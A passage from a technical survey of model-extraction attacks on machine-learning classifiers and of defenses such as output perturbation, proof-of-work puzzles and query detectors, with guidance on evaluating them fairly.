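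### Knowledge hidden in a pre-trained model

The table also shows that an attacker can gain a lot from pre-training before sending any queries. With 1,000 synthetic images, the pre-trained ResNet-18 copy was almost as accurate as the SimpleNet copy was with 45,000. The copies also differ in architecture, so pre-training may not explain the whole difference. However, the gap on original images shrinks from 32 points at 1,000 queries to five at 45,000, which suggests that SimpleNet can learn the task reasonably well and that its lack of pre-training accounts for much of its disadvantage at small budgets.

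A pre-trained network has learned from a large collection of images, some of which may resemble the victim's training data. In one study that Oliynyk and colleagues cite, the pre-training images overlapped with the victim's training set. An attacker who starts from such a network has original data even if every query is an unrelated picture.

Attacks described as "data-free" can still depend on the same kind of knowledge. Oliynyk and colleagues made their synthetic images with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on real pictures. They prompted it with class names and, for birds, with about thirty kinds, such as "cassowary photo" and "nuthatch photo". To do this, an attacker must know the victim's classes and have a generator that can draw them. Public generators can draw birds and trucks well but may be of little use for a rare industrial defect.

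Whether the victim was pre-trained also affects how closely an attacker can copy it. When SimpleNet learned from 45,000 synthetic images, it agreed on 68% of test images with each of two victims trained from scratch, but on only 51% with a pre-trained victim. A researcher who tests a defense on a pre-trained victim, using a copy trained from scratch, could credit the defense with resistance the victim already had. Running the same attack without the defense would reveal this.

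### What the victim's answers add

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of an attack's success comes from data the attacker already has. It describes an attacker as a triple (*D*_IND, *D*_OOD, Π) of in-distribution data, out-of-distribution data, and a policy for choosing which inputs to send to the target model. Published attacks differ in all three, so one attack may produce a better copy than another because it starts with better data rather than because it uses a better policy.

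In one evaluation, the baseline attacker has a random part of the victim's real training set, without its labels, and queries the victim only with that data. The victim returns a probability for every class. The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With 10% of the training data, the copy reached 79.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 95.54%, and 77.85% on MNLI, compared with 83.64%. With 50%, the copies reached 92.09% on CIFAR-10 and 81.94% on MNLI.

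These figures depend on the training recipe as well as the data. With 5,000 images, a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set, Oliynyk and colleagues' pre-trained ResNet-18 was about ten points more accurate, although it learned only from labels.

Shafran and colleagues then let the attacker also send out-of-distribution queries, up to a total number of queries equal to the size of the training set. These extra queries improved the copy by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the CIFAR-10 data, but by at most 1.4% when it had half. Some of this difference was unavoidable, because the copy made with half the data was already within 3.5 points of the victim.

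The kind of extra input made a large difference for attackers with little data. An attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set reached 47.24% by adding images of random pixels and 75.33% by adding photographs of house numbers. House numbers are unrelated to the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 also consists of photographs.

Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to in-distribution data matters more than the policy for choosing queries. Oliynyk and colleagues' measurements support this. With 10,000 synthetic images chosen at random, their pre-trained copy of the same ResNet-34 was 73.7% accurate. Active learning, a policy that picks the most informative images, raised this to 78.5%. Random choice gave 84.8% with CINIC-10 images and 92.0% with CIFAR-10 images.

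*Beyond Labeling Oracles* compares three sources of labels for the baseline attacker's inputs: the victim's probabilities, the victim's top labels, and the true labels from the dataset. Copies trained on each were almost equally accurate and usually learned at about the same speed. For an attacker with enough in-distribution data, the victim is just a "labeling oracle", a service that names what is in each picture.

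Probabilities helped attackers who had little relevant data. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 data plus random images, using probabilities raised the copy's accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24%. With 10% of the data, it added only 1.25 points.

This probably explains an apparent conflict with earlier research. Oliynyk and colleagues list six papers that compared labels with probabilities, all of which found that probabilities produce better copies. In five of them, the attackers used unrelated or synthetic data. In the sixth, by Juuti and colleagues, the attackers had real images of the right kind and gained at most three points of agreement from probabilities.

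An attacker with good data can discard the victim model's output probabilities and lose almost no accuracy, so defenses that distort only those probabilities can protect against theft only when the attacker's data are poor.

### A victim that misleads on unusual inputs

Queries unrelated to customers' inputs help an attacker because the victim's answers to them reveal something about how it behaves on ordinary inputs. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a model that separates two classes by the line *y* = α*x*. An attacker can find α with two queries anywhere on the line, even far from the inputs that customers send. If the owner bends the line once on each side of the customers' region, the model's answers to customers stay the same, but an attacker who doesn't know where that region lies has to estimate five numbers instead of one.

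To test this on real models, Shafran and colleagues altered the victim so that it checks the original model's highest class probability for each input. If that probability is above a threshold, the victim returns the original answer. If it is below, a second module returns a wrong answer that looks plausible. The module finds which of several reference points the input most resembles, switches to a different class, and draws a realistic list of probabilities for that class. For example, a cat picture that resembles some beagles might always get an answer typical of a boxer. Because similar inputs get similar answers, the victim looks like an ordinary classifier to the attacker.

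This isolates the information that leaks through unusual inputs. If out-of-distribution queries help only because of that leak, their benefit should disappear with the altered victim. On CIFAR-10 it largely did, and the copy's accuracy fell to about the baseline attacker's or below it, even when the attacker sent 20 million synthetic queries. The drop was largest for attackers with the least in-distribution data. The effect was weaker on MNLI when the extra queries were Wikipedia sentences or strings of random words. These share many words with the real task, so the victim gave high-confidence predictions for them and they passed the check.

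However, the alteration also affected ordinary inputs, because Shafran and colleagues lowered the model's confidence before the check to catch more unusual ones. The altered CIFAR-10 victim's own accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.4% with a threshold of 75%, 84.1% with 90%, 60.4% with 95%, and 2.32% with 99%. At the strictest settings, a copy may be poor because the victim it learned from also gave wrong answers to ordinary images. Only the 75% threshold comes close to changing the victim's answers to unusual inputs alone. Shafran and colleagues present the altered victim as a way to measure attacks, not as a defense.

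Another of their measurements shows that a model's confidence is an unreliable sign that an input is familiar. The unadjusted CIFAR-10 victim was more than 90% confident about 59% of random-pixel images. The adjustment, which halves the model's raw scores before converting them to probabilities, reduced that share to 0.00001%. A defense that uses confidence to recognize unusual inputs has to address this problem first.

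### Adaptive Misinformation

Adaptive Misinformation, the 2019 defense by Kariyappa and Qureshi, works on the same principle. It releases

*y*′ = (1 − α) *f*(*x*) + α *f̃*(*x*), with α = 1/(1 + e^(ν(*y*max − τ))),

where *f* is the victim, *f̃* is a second network trained to be wrong, *y*max is the victim's highest class probability, and τ is the threshold. They set ν to 1,000, which makes the formula almost a switch. With τ = 0.8, an input with a top probability of 0.81 gets the victim's answer almost unchanged, while one at 0.79 gets the second network's.

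To counter overconfidence, Adaptive Misinformation trains the victim to spread its probability evenly over the classes on a set of outlier images. It trains a second network to minimize −log(1 − *f̃*ᵧ(*x*)), where *f̃*ᵧ is the probability that network gives the true class, so the network learns to rule out the right answer. Prediction Poisoning instead blends in part of the true answer. On digits and flowers, copies made under Prediction Poisoning stayed close to 50% accurate even when the perturbation was strong enough to reduce the victim's own accuracy to zero.

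The main tests used Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries. The attacker sent images of letters to a digit classifier, CIFAR-100 images to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and ImageNet photographs to a flower classifier. These conditions favor the defense because most queries are unlike the victim's training data and get misleading answers.

The defense that limited the copied flower classifier to 14.3% accuracy also lowered the victim's accuracy for honest customers from 98.2% to 91.1%. The loss of less than 0.5% reported in the paper's abstract doesn't apply to this stricter setting.

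The defense should be much weaker against an attacker who has real photographs of the right flowers. At the 91.1% setting, about nine in ten of those photographs would get the right label, and a copy trained on these labels is very unlikely to be only 14.3% accurate. Shafran and colleagues argue more generally that no defense can stop an attacker who sends only in-distribution inputs without also making the model less useful on those inputs.

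Kariyappa and Qureshi's experiments didn't include an attacker with plenty of in-distribution data. Their second attack, Papernot and colleagues' method, started from 150 real examples and altered them over six rounds. When this attacker trained on top labels, Adaptive Misinformation was only comparable to Prediction Poisoning or slightly better. The altered examples still tended to get low confidence, so this attack didn't test the defense with ordinary inputs either.

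The altered victim in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* is closer to a direct test because it works on the same principle as Adaptive Misinformation. It harmed attackers less as their share of the training data grew. Tang and colleagues' results for Adaptive Misinformation itself suggest the same pattern. When an oblivious attacker copied their Caltech256 classifier with ImageNet photographs, the defense lowered the copy's accuracy by only about seven points. Shafran and colleagues suspect that ImageNet closely resembles Caltech256, which would explain why so many queries got useful answers. Tang and colleagues may also have used a milder threshold, so the comparison with the flower experiment is only suggestive.

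Kariyappa and Qureshi consider an attacker who keeps only the confident answers, on the assumption that these come from the real model. They reply that few queries would qualify, so the attacker would need many more of them, and that the service could adjust the confidence of either network to disguise the difference. The first reply assumes that the attacker has no reliable source of in-distribution inputs, which was more plausible in 2019 than it is now that public image generators exist. The three victim models in Oliynyk and colleagues' study correctly labeled between 88% and 97% of generated images. This suggests, but does not prove, that many such images would pass a confidence check.

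### Is the threat exaggerated?

Shafran and colleagues conclude that "the practical threat posed by ME [model extraction] attacks is often exaggerated". They argue that an attacker with a reasonable query budget needs in-distribution data, and that someone who has such data gets little from the victim model except labels. For many tasks, online labeling services also sell labels, possibly for less. The attacker's costs are then comparable to those of training a model honestly.

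The argument is strongest for tasks like CIFAR-10, where anyone can label the images, and weaker when labelling needs an expert. A hospital may have thousands of unlabelled scans and too few radiologists to read them, so a diagnostic model that labels scans cheaply would be well worth stealing. Shafran and colleagues concede that the victim may be the cheapest source of labels for medical data. The dog-breed company is in a similar position, because anyone can download photographs of dogs but fewer people can tell a harrier from a beagle.

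They also argue that an attacker who could reliably pick out in-distribution inputs would already be close to having a classifier. They base this on a proof by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. The proof concerns inputs altered to deceive the detector, so the argument applies less well to an attacker collecting ordinary inputs. For example, someone who can't name any dog breeds can still recognize photographs of dogs and collect them to query a breed classifier.

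How much data the attacker must already have also depends on how the copy is graded. The baseline attacker has the victim's training images, which few outsiders could get. Oliynyk and colleagues' CINIC-10 copy reached 89.4% with images of the same subjects, even if some of those images weren't truly from another source. Shafran and colleagues themselves found that 5% of the training data was enough to copy the victim successfully on simpler tasks, such as recognizing house numbers.

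The other objection is that *Beyond Labeling Oracles* measures success by accuracy on the victim's task and leaves fidelity out of its scope. True labels can replace the victim's answers for a thief but not for a reconnaissance attacker, because they don't include the victim's mistakes. The experiments are good evidence that much of the accuracy of many published attacks comes from the attacker's data, but they don't show that reconnaissance is expensive or that stealing expert labels is pointless.

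### Data for an informative defense test

A test that uses only unrelated images measures protection against attackers who have nothing better. Adaptive Misinformation assumes that attackers query with such images, so this test does not challenge its assumption. Oliynyk and colleagues' audit recommends testing defenses against a well-informed attacker, whose data would be unlabelled inputs from the victim's own distribution. The audit also suggests that same-subject data may be the most practical case for image classifiers. Of the attack papers tabulated in *Attackers Can Do Better*, 18% studied same-subject data, compared with 49% for unrelated images.

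Giving the attacker as much in-distribution data as possible isn't the best test either. An attacker with half of the victim's training images can nearly match the victim by labelling them without querying it, so no defense could lower the copy's accuracy much. Shafran and colleagues recommend concentrating on attackers with 0–5% of the training data, who gain the most from the victim's answers. A test could give the attacker 0%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data, and fill the rest of a fixed budget once with images of the same subject and once with unrelated images. If the defense sharply lowers the copy's accuracy at 0% but hardly at all at 5%, it depends on the attacker having almost no relevant data.

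The researcher should keep the copy's architecture and pre-training the same throughout and name the images used for pre-training. For a defense that treats unusual inputs differently, it also helps to report the share of queries that got misleading answers, both for the attacker and for honest customers. When the two shares are nearly equal, the defense can't mislead the attacker more often without also misleading customers more often.

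In a small test of this kind, Oliynyk and colleagues attacked victims with original, same-subject and synthetic images while two defenses, one perturbing inputs and the other outputs, changed about 1% of the victim's labels. In most cases the copy's performance fell by no more than 1%. They conclude that no current defense of this active kind can stop label-only attacks on image classifiers. That is a broad claim to base on two defenses, neither of which was designed to give misleading answers to unusual inputs. But all the attackers had images of the right subjects, and the defenses left them about 99% of the labels unchanged to learn from.

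## How many queries the attacker can make, and at what cost

An attacker may need far fewer queries to copy an image classifier if they already have images like the ones it was trained on. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) lists typical numbers of queries for attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Attackers with images from the victim's own distribution send fewer than 10,000 queries, Knockoff Nets sends up to 50,000, and Papernot and colleagues' attack sends up to 150,000. A data-free attack, which uses no real images, sends 20 million.

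The data-free attack needs so many queries because the attacker has to generate every image. The attacker trains an image generator alongside the copy and rewards the generator for producing images on which the copy and the victim disagree. Shafran and colleagues cite research showing that this attack becomes far less successful with a smaller query budget. A defense that makes queries scarce or expensive could therefore stop the data-free attacker while barely affecting an attacker who has good photographs.

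### Units of a budget

Most papers count queries. For attacks that recover a model's weights, queries per parameter is more informative because it can be compared across victims of different sizes. The equation-solving attack on logistic regression needs about one query per parameter. Jagielski and colleagues' weight-recovery attack used about 12 per parameter on networks of both 12,500 and 400,000 parameters. The ratio means little for attacks that train a substitute. For example, 45,000 labels were enough to make a good copy of a ResNet-34, which has more than 20 million parameters.

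Companies usually charge for each query, so a query budget can be expressed in money. Language-model providers charge by the token, so tokens are the natural unit for attacks on their models. A budget can also be expressed in time. If a service answers one query per second, 3,000 queries take 50 minutes and 20 million take 231 days. If the service instead limits each account to 1,000 queries, the data-free attacker needs 20,000 accounts to make 20 million.

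### A lower curve or a longer one

A score at a single budget is one point on a curve of the copy's quality against the number of queries. A defense can lower the whole curve, or it can shift the curve so that the attacker gets the same copy for more queries. These invented figures show the copy's accuracy under one defense of each kind:

| Queries | No defense | Defense C | Defense D |
|---|---|---|---|
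| 1,000 | 50% | 42% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 55% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 64% | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 67% | 85% |

Under defense D, an attacker needs ten times as many queries to make a copy of any given quality. Under defense C, the copy's quality levels off, and even a million queries don't produce the 70% copy that an attacker can get from an undefended service with 10,000. A researcher who tested only 10,000 queries would prefer D, while one who tested a million would find C better by 18 points.

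Whether D is worth having depends on the price of a query. At a tenth of a cent per query, D raises the cost of an 85% copy from $100 to $1,000, which might deter a student but not a rival company. The increase could matter a lot if the attacker had to find ten times as many photographs.

Reverse Sigmoid behaved like D against the attacker who trained only on top labels. That attacker needed about four times as many queries. Reporting both the number of queries the attacker needs for a given quality and the quality at a given budget would make such shifts visible.

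### When stealing costs less than labeling

Shafran and colleagues compare the cost of stealing a model with the cost of labeling data to build one. Suppose the owner labels *n* inputs, paying *p* for each label and *c* to collect each input, and the attacker sends *n*ₐ queries at a price of *p*ₐ each, with a collection cost of *c*ₐ. Stealing pays when

*n*ₐ(*p*ₐ + *c*ₐ) < *n*(*p* + *c*).

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. At four cents per label, labeling them all costs $2,400, and Shafran and colleagues treat collecting the images as practically free. The data-free attacker has no collection costs either, so the attack pays only if

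20,000,000 × *p*ₐ < $2,400, which means *p*ₐ < $0.00012.

An attacker who sends 3,000 in-distribution images can pay up to $0.80 per answer without spending more than $2,400. If the service charged one cent per query, this attack would cost $30, and one that needed 20 million queries would cost $200,000.

Shafran and colleagues conclude that the data-free attack is not worthwhile if the provider charges even a minimal price. That is true at one cent per query, but real prices have been much lower. Tramèr and colleagues paid seven cents for 650 queries to Amazon's digit model. At that rate, 20 million queries would cost about $2,200, just under the break-even point. That model was simple, and a deep network may cost more to query.

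The formula leaves out training, although Shafran and colleagues list it as one of the three main costs of producing a model. They note that the data-free attack needs a lot of computation, so its true break-even price is lower than $0.00012. The formula also omits what the owner spent on training and failed experiments.

More seriously, the calculation compares unequal models. With 10% of the training data, Shafran and colleagues' copy was about 16 points less accurate than the victim. The attacker with 3,000 images has even less data, yet the formula compares the cost of that attacker's copy with the cost of labeling the victim's full training set. A fairer comparison is with the cost of labeling the same 3,000 images, which is $120 at four cents each. The break-even price then falls from 80 cents to four cents. Shafran and colleagues' experiments support this comparison, because true labels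 trained copies about as well as the victim's answers did.

The result also depends on what a label costs. If a specialist charged $5 to read each of 60,000 medical scans, labeling them would cost $300,000, and a data-free attack with 20 million queries would be cheaper if each query cost less than 1.5 cents. The comparison doesn't apply to an attacker who needs the victim's own answers to craft adversarial examples.

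If a defense like D makes the attacker need ten times as many queries, the break-even price per query falls to a tenth of what it was.

### Charging for answers in computing time

Dziedzic and colleagues leave the victim's answers unchanged but require users to solve a computational puzzle to get them. With each batch of queries, the service sends the user a string of characters. The user has to find a suffix such that hashing the string and suffix together, which scrambles them into a number, gives a result starting with *k* zeros in binary. The only practical method is to try one suffix after another, which takes 2^*k* attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the user's work. The service can check a solution with a single hash.

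The service sets the difficulty of the work an account must do by estimating how much its queries have revealed. The owner trains a group of models on its own data (50 of them for CIFAR-10) and has them vote on each query. When nearly all of them agree, the answer reveals little about any particular training record, so the query adds little to the account's total. A split vote adds more. The service compares the total with what an honest user would have reached after the same number of queries, and the required work grows exponentially with the difference.

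These are the results for a CIFAR-10 victim:

| Source of the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Knockoff Nets with CIFAR-100 images | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Knockoff Nets with CIFAR-100 images | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 23.9 hours | 87.8% |
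| Data-free attack | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| MixMatch with in-distribution images | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

Honest users wait 23% longer on CIFAR-10 and 3% longer on house numbers, well within the doubling that Dziedzic and colleagues accepted. The Knockoff Nets attack takes more than 160 times as long on CIFAR-10. Dziedzic and colleagues say in their summary that the time rises more than a hundredfold for most attackers, but the largest increase on house numbers was about 40-fold, and the data-free attack took 5 to 19 times as long across the three datasets in their main comparison.

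The attacker who makes the best copy uses MixMatch and does almost no extra computation. MixMatch is a semi-supervised method that here combines 8,000 labeled images with as many unlabeled ones. Its queries are ordinary images, so the puzzles are as easy as an honest customer's. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that an attacker may be unable to collect such images. They simulated honest users with images from the victim's own distribution, but a real customer's images may differ. For example, an animal shelter that sent blurry photographs of mixed-breed dogs might split the vote often enough to get the hard puzzles meant for attackers.

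A large relative increase in computing time can also cost little money. If processor time cost ten cents an hour, the 30,000-query Knockoff attack would cost about $2.40 in computing, compared with $2,400 for labeling CIFAR-10. The attacker can also avoid waiting a day by solving puzzles for different queries on several machines at once. Harder puzzles would raise the attacker's bill, but also that of any honest customer whose inputs looked unusual.

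### What detectors look for

A detector is meant to stop the attack before the attacker has enough answers. PRADA, by Juuti and colleagues, measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier query that got the same label. For an honest customer, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. An attacker who creates images by shifting earlier ones in fixed steps produces many distances of the same size. Once it has 100 distances, PRADA starts testing the distances for normality and raises an alarm when the test score falls below a threshold.

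On handwritten digits, with no false alarms, PRADA detected Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries and Juuti and colleagues' own attack after 130. Tramèr and colleagues' attack begins with random images, and PRADA detected it only after 5,560 queries, when the attack started searching between those images. On traffic signs, PRADA missed Juuti and colleagues' attack at two of three thresholds. It detected the attack at the third, but also raised many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached.

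SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) looks for accounts that send many similar inputs. Like PRADA, it depends on how the attacker makes synthetic queries. The Knockoff Nets attack uses natural photographs that needn't resemble each other, and *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) describes SEAT as ineffective against it. *D-ADD* reports the same weakness in PRADA.

HODA instead looks at how hard each query is for the victim to classify. The owner saves snapshots of the victim during training. When a query arrives, every snapshot classifies it, and the query's hardness is the point in training after which its label stops changing. Labels for most ordinary images stop changing early, while labels for images unlike the training data tend to keep changing until late. HODA counts how many of an account's queries fall at each level of hardness and raises an alarm if this distribution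 differs too much from that of normal images.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues compared HODA with PRADA and with VarDetect, which Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*. VarDetect compresses an account's recent queries with a neural network and compares their distribution with that of the training data. For a CIFAR-10 victim, the detection rates were:

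| Detector | Queries observed | Papernot and colleagues' attack | Knockoff Nets with CIFAR-100 images | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 500 | 96.7% | 4.4% | 0.05% |
| VarDetect | 500 | 100% | 73.8% | 0.13% |
| HODA | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.02% |

This comparison comes from the HODA paper, which set VarDetect's threshold by HODA's own rule, so VarDetect might do better with another setting. PRADA's failure against Knockoff Nets is more convincing, because PRADA relies on synthetic queries to detect an attack and Knockoff Nets sends none. The version of HODA in the table also adds computation, since the service must run 11 models for every query.

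### One thief among ten thousand accounts

Suppose the dog company has 10,000 accounts, one of which belongs to a thief. Its detector catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. On average, it flags about 100 honest customers and 0.9 thieves, so the chance that a flagged account belongs to the thief is

0.9/(0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%.

Fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts belongs to a thief. But with HODA's reported detection rate of 100% and false-positive rate of 0.02%, the company would flag the thief and about two honest customers, few enough for its staff to investigate easily.

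The 0.02% false alarm rate depends on what honest customers send. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues took both their simulated customers' images and the images they used to set the threshold from the CIFAR-10 test set. When the customers instead sent photographs of the same kinds of objects from STL-10, the false alarm rate rose to 5.27%. In the example, that would mean flagging more than 500 honest customers along with the one thief. According to Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, a higher threshold would remove almost all of these false alarms with almost no loss of detection, but the company would first have to know what its less typical customers send.

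False alarm rates also depend on how many queries they cover. Juuti and colleagues count false alarms per block of 50 queries, and PRADA's rate on traffic signs was 0.1% when they left out the approaching car. A customer who sends 6,000 queries goes through 120 blocks. At that rate, the customer would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm if alarms in different blocks were independent.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the service does next. Oliynyk and colleagues note in their survey that detection alone cannot protect a model. Juuti and colleagues suggest blocking the account or returning the second or third most likely class, and either would be a serious mistake if the customer were honest. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues suggest changing the outputs more as an account looks more suspicious, which would reduce the harm to customers who are only slightly unusual.

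### The copy at the moment of the alarm

Evaluations should score a detector by the quality of a substitute trained on the answers the attacker received before the service cut off the account. A detector that catches every attacker at the 10,000th query has a detection rate of 100%, but the MixMatch attacker already had a 91.7% accurate copy after 8,000 queries.

In Juuti and colleagues' tests of PRADA, the alarm sounds on the digit classifier after 130 queries, when the attacker already has labels for 100 real digits. A copy trained on those 100 labels agrees with the victim on 82.9% of test images, compared with 97.9% after 102,400 queries. The alarm comes too late to prevent a fairly good copy but early enough to prevent most evasion, because only 6.5% of targeted adversarial examples transfer from that copy to the victim, compared with 39.3% after the full attack.

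Papernot and colleagues' attack also starts with 100 real digits, but its copy agrees with the victim on only 40.0% of images at that point. The 43-point difference between the attacks comes from how they train the copy, which PRADA can't influence. A detector's protection can therefore weaken as attackers learn to train better copies from the answers they get before the alarm.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that Knockoff Nets, using 50,000 CIFAR-100 images, produces a 79.86% accurate copy of their undefended CIFAR-10 victim model. Their detector, HODA, detects the attack after 100 queries, and copies trained on 100 answers were 17.1% accurate on average. They compare this with 68.5% under a defense by Kariyappa and co-workers that answers with an ensemble of diverse models. The comparison favors HODA because its attacker gets only 100 answers, while the other attacker uses a full query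 budget. The comparison also holds only if the attacker can't open a second account.

### More than one account

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could split 50,000 queries among 500 accounts, but they argue that registering 500 email addresses or phone numbers would greatly increase the cost. That depends on the price of an account. At a dollar each, the accounts would cost $500, well below the $2,400 labeling bill. Juuti and colleagues also concede that an attacker with enough accounts can get around PRADA.

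Puzzles have a similar weakness, because their difficulty depends on each account's history. Suppose the work doubles for every 1,000 units an account goes over the expected total. An account 10,000 units over would face puzzles 1,024 times as hard as normal, while ten accounts each 1,000 over would face puzzles only twice as hard. Dziedzic and colleagues say that the attacker would still have to solve puzzles on every account. They suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately to remove the advantage of splitting queries across accounts, but leave testing this to future work.

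Some detectors try to avoid relying on a single account. *FDINet* (2023) measures how far the victim model's internal features for incoming queries deviate from those for its training data, and raises an alarm after 50 queries. It also compares these deviations between accounts to find attackers who work together. *SAME* (2023) hides parts of each query, reconstructs it with a network trained on the victim's data, and uses the result to compute an anomaly score. Scoring each query separately works regardless of who sent it, but loses the evidence in patterns across queries. Pal and colleagues chose to monitor accounts instead because honest customers occasionally send odd inputs, and an alarm for each one could overwhelm the provider's security staff.

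An attacker can also stay on one account and hide the attack among harmless queries. Juuti and colleagues estimate that evading PRADA takes three to ten extra queries for each useful one. This is a lower bound, because they calculated which distances would fool the test but didn't create images with those distances, and several simple ways of making such images failed. Against HODA, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated an attacker who used 1,000 normal images for 90% of the queries, repeating them as necessary. The attack then needed ten times as many queries, but HODA still couldn't reliably detect Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 queries. Against attackers who adapt in this way, a detector works like defense D and raises the price of the copy.

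Plotting the copy's accuracy against the number of accounts would show how much protection a detector gives. For HODA on CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy is 17.1% with one account and about 80% with 500. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues don't report the accuracy for numbers in between, such as 50 accounts, with which an attacker could collect 5,000 answers.

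## What the defended result is compared with

Suppose a copy of the dog-breed classifier is 80% accurate when the company's defense is on. If the attacker could have built an equally accurate model without sending any queries, they gained nothing by copying the classifier. If the copy would have been just as accurate without the defense, the defense didn't help. The 80% figure alone doesn't distinguish these cases or show how much the defense worsened the service for honest customers.

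### Four comparison points

A researcher can compare the defended copy with four other models. In this example, which uses invented accuracies, the copy trained on the full defended outputs is 80% accurate.

| Comparison point | What the model learns from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No-query baseline | Whatever the attacker has before querying the victim | 70% |
| Undefended substitute | The victim's clean outputs | 90% |
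| Hard-label substitute | Only the top answers of the defended service | 87% |
| True-label model | The correct labels for the same inputs | 91% |

The true-label model shows how well the attacker would do by paying people to label the same photographs. Its 91% result suggests that the victim is worth no more to this attacker than a labeling service, as Shafran and colleagues found for attackers with good data. The comparison works only when the inputs belong to the victim's classes, because other photographs, such as one of a bus, have no correct breed label.

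The no-query baseline is the hardest to define because it should be the best model this attacker could build alone, perhaps from a pre-trained network and a few labelled photographs. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) come close to including one in a test on a model that labels Wikipedia comments as normal or toxic. They compare the copies with a "naive" classifier that guesses at random and is therefore 50% accurate. But if nine in ten comments were normal, a program that called every comment normal would be 90% accurate without a single query, while their undefended copy was 85% accurate after 1,000 queries. They also report the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of toxic comments found and would be zero for such a program.

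### The share of the gain that remains

Let *B* be the score of the no-query baseline, *U* that of the undefended substitute and *D* that of the defended one. The share of the gain from stealing that remains under the defense is

*R* = (*D* − *B*)/(*U* − *B*).

In the example, *R* = (80 − 70)/(90 − 70) = 0.5, so half the gain remains. Leaving out the baseline would make the defense look much weaker, because the copy kept 80/90, or 89%, of its accuracy. An *R* of 1 means the defense gave no protection, and an *R* of 0 means the attacker gained nothing. If *R* is negative, the copy is worse than the model the attacker could have built alone, and an attacker who notices will use that model instead. The formula also works for agreement and adversarial transfer, as long as all three scores use the same measure and test inputs.

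The ratio becomes unstable when stealing gains the attacker little even without a defense. If the three scores have independent standard errors *s*_B, *s*_U and *s*_D, the standard error of *R* is approximately

√(*s*_D² + *R*²*s*_U² + (1 − *R*)²*s*_B²)/(*U* − *B*).

If each score has an error of one point, *R* in the example is 0.5 ± 0.06. If the baseline were 88% and the defended copy scored 89%, *R* would still be 0.5, but its error would be about 0.61, which is compatible with either complete protection or none. Jagielski and colleagues' attack on the classifier trained on Instagram photographs has this problem, because the victim's answers raised the copy's fidelity by only about 1.1 points. In such cases, a paper should report the three scores and their errors and leave out the ratio.

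A defense that never changes the top answer must be compared with the hard-label substitute, a copy trained only on labels, because any attacker can discard the altered probabilities. In the invented example, an attacker who does this gets 87%, so *R* is 0.85 rather than 0.5. In Chen, Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a copy trained only on labels was 83.78% accurate under all six defenses that preserved the top answer, compared with 87.42% for the undefended copy. One of the six, ModelGuard-W, appears to lower the copy's accuracy by 12.5 points when the attacker trains on the probabilities, but an attacker who can choose either method loses at most 3.6 points. This limit varies with the task. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) reports that training only on labels lowered the copy's accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 but by up to 23.4 on CUB200, which has 200 classes.

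### What honest customers lose

A defense can harm customers in several ways, and each needs its own measure. The share of top labels that the defense changes matters to customers who use only the label. The defended service's accuracy measures how many labels are correct, but it can fail to reveal that labels changed, as it did for Reverse Sigmoid on CIFAR-10. The ℓ1 distance between clean and defended probabilities matters to customers who use the full list of probabilities.

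Calibration, the fourth measure, describes whether stated confidence can be trusted. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right on about 90% of the photographs to which it gives 90% confidence. To measure this, a researcher sorts *N* test inputs into bins by confidence and computes

Calibration error = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|,

where *n*_b is the number of inputs in bin *b*.

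The measures can give conflicting results when a defense raises the "temperature" of a classifier's output, which flattens the probabilities without changing their order. At a temperature of 2, each probability is replaced by its square root and the list is rescaled to sum to 1, so (0.9, 0.1, 0) becomes (0.75, 0.25, 0). The top answer and the accuracy stay the same, and the ℓ1 distance is 0.3, but the effect on calibration depends on how often the classifier was right on such photographs. If it was right on 90% of them, its confidence is now 15 points too low. If it was right on only 75%, the defense has corrected its calibration.

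Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, warn that a defense can game a utility test based on classification error by raising the temperature. They therefore exclude results with an average ℓ1 distance above 1, which removes every Reverse Sigmoid result at a fixed loss of accuracy. With the distance limited to 0.5, Reverse Sigmoid barely affected the theft of their CIFAR-10 classifier. Neither they nor Orekondy and colleagues measure calibration.

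Customers may also have to wait longer. On Caltech256, Prediction Poisoning raised the average time per answer from about 5 milliseconds to 816.

### Prediction Poisoning

Orekondy and colleagues try to send the copy's training in the wrong direction while limiting how much each answer changes. Let *G* be a matrix with one row per class, where each row is the change to the copy's parameters that would make that class more likely. Training on the clean answer *y* moves the parameters in the direction *G*ᵀ*y*. The defense chooses the released answer *ŷ* to maximize

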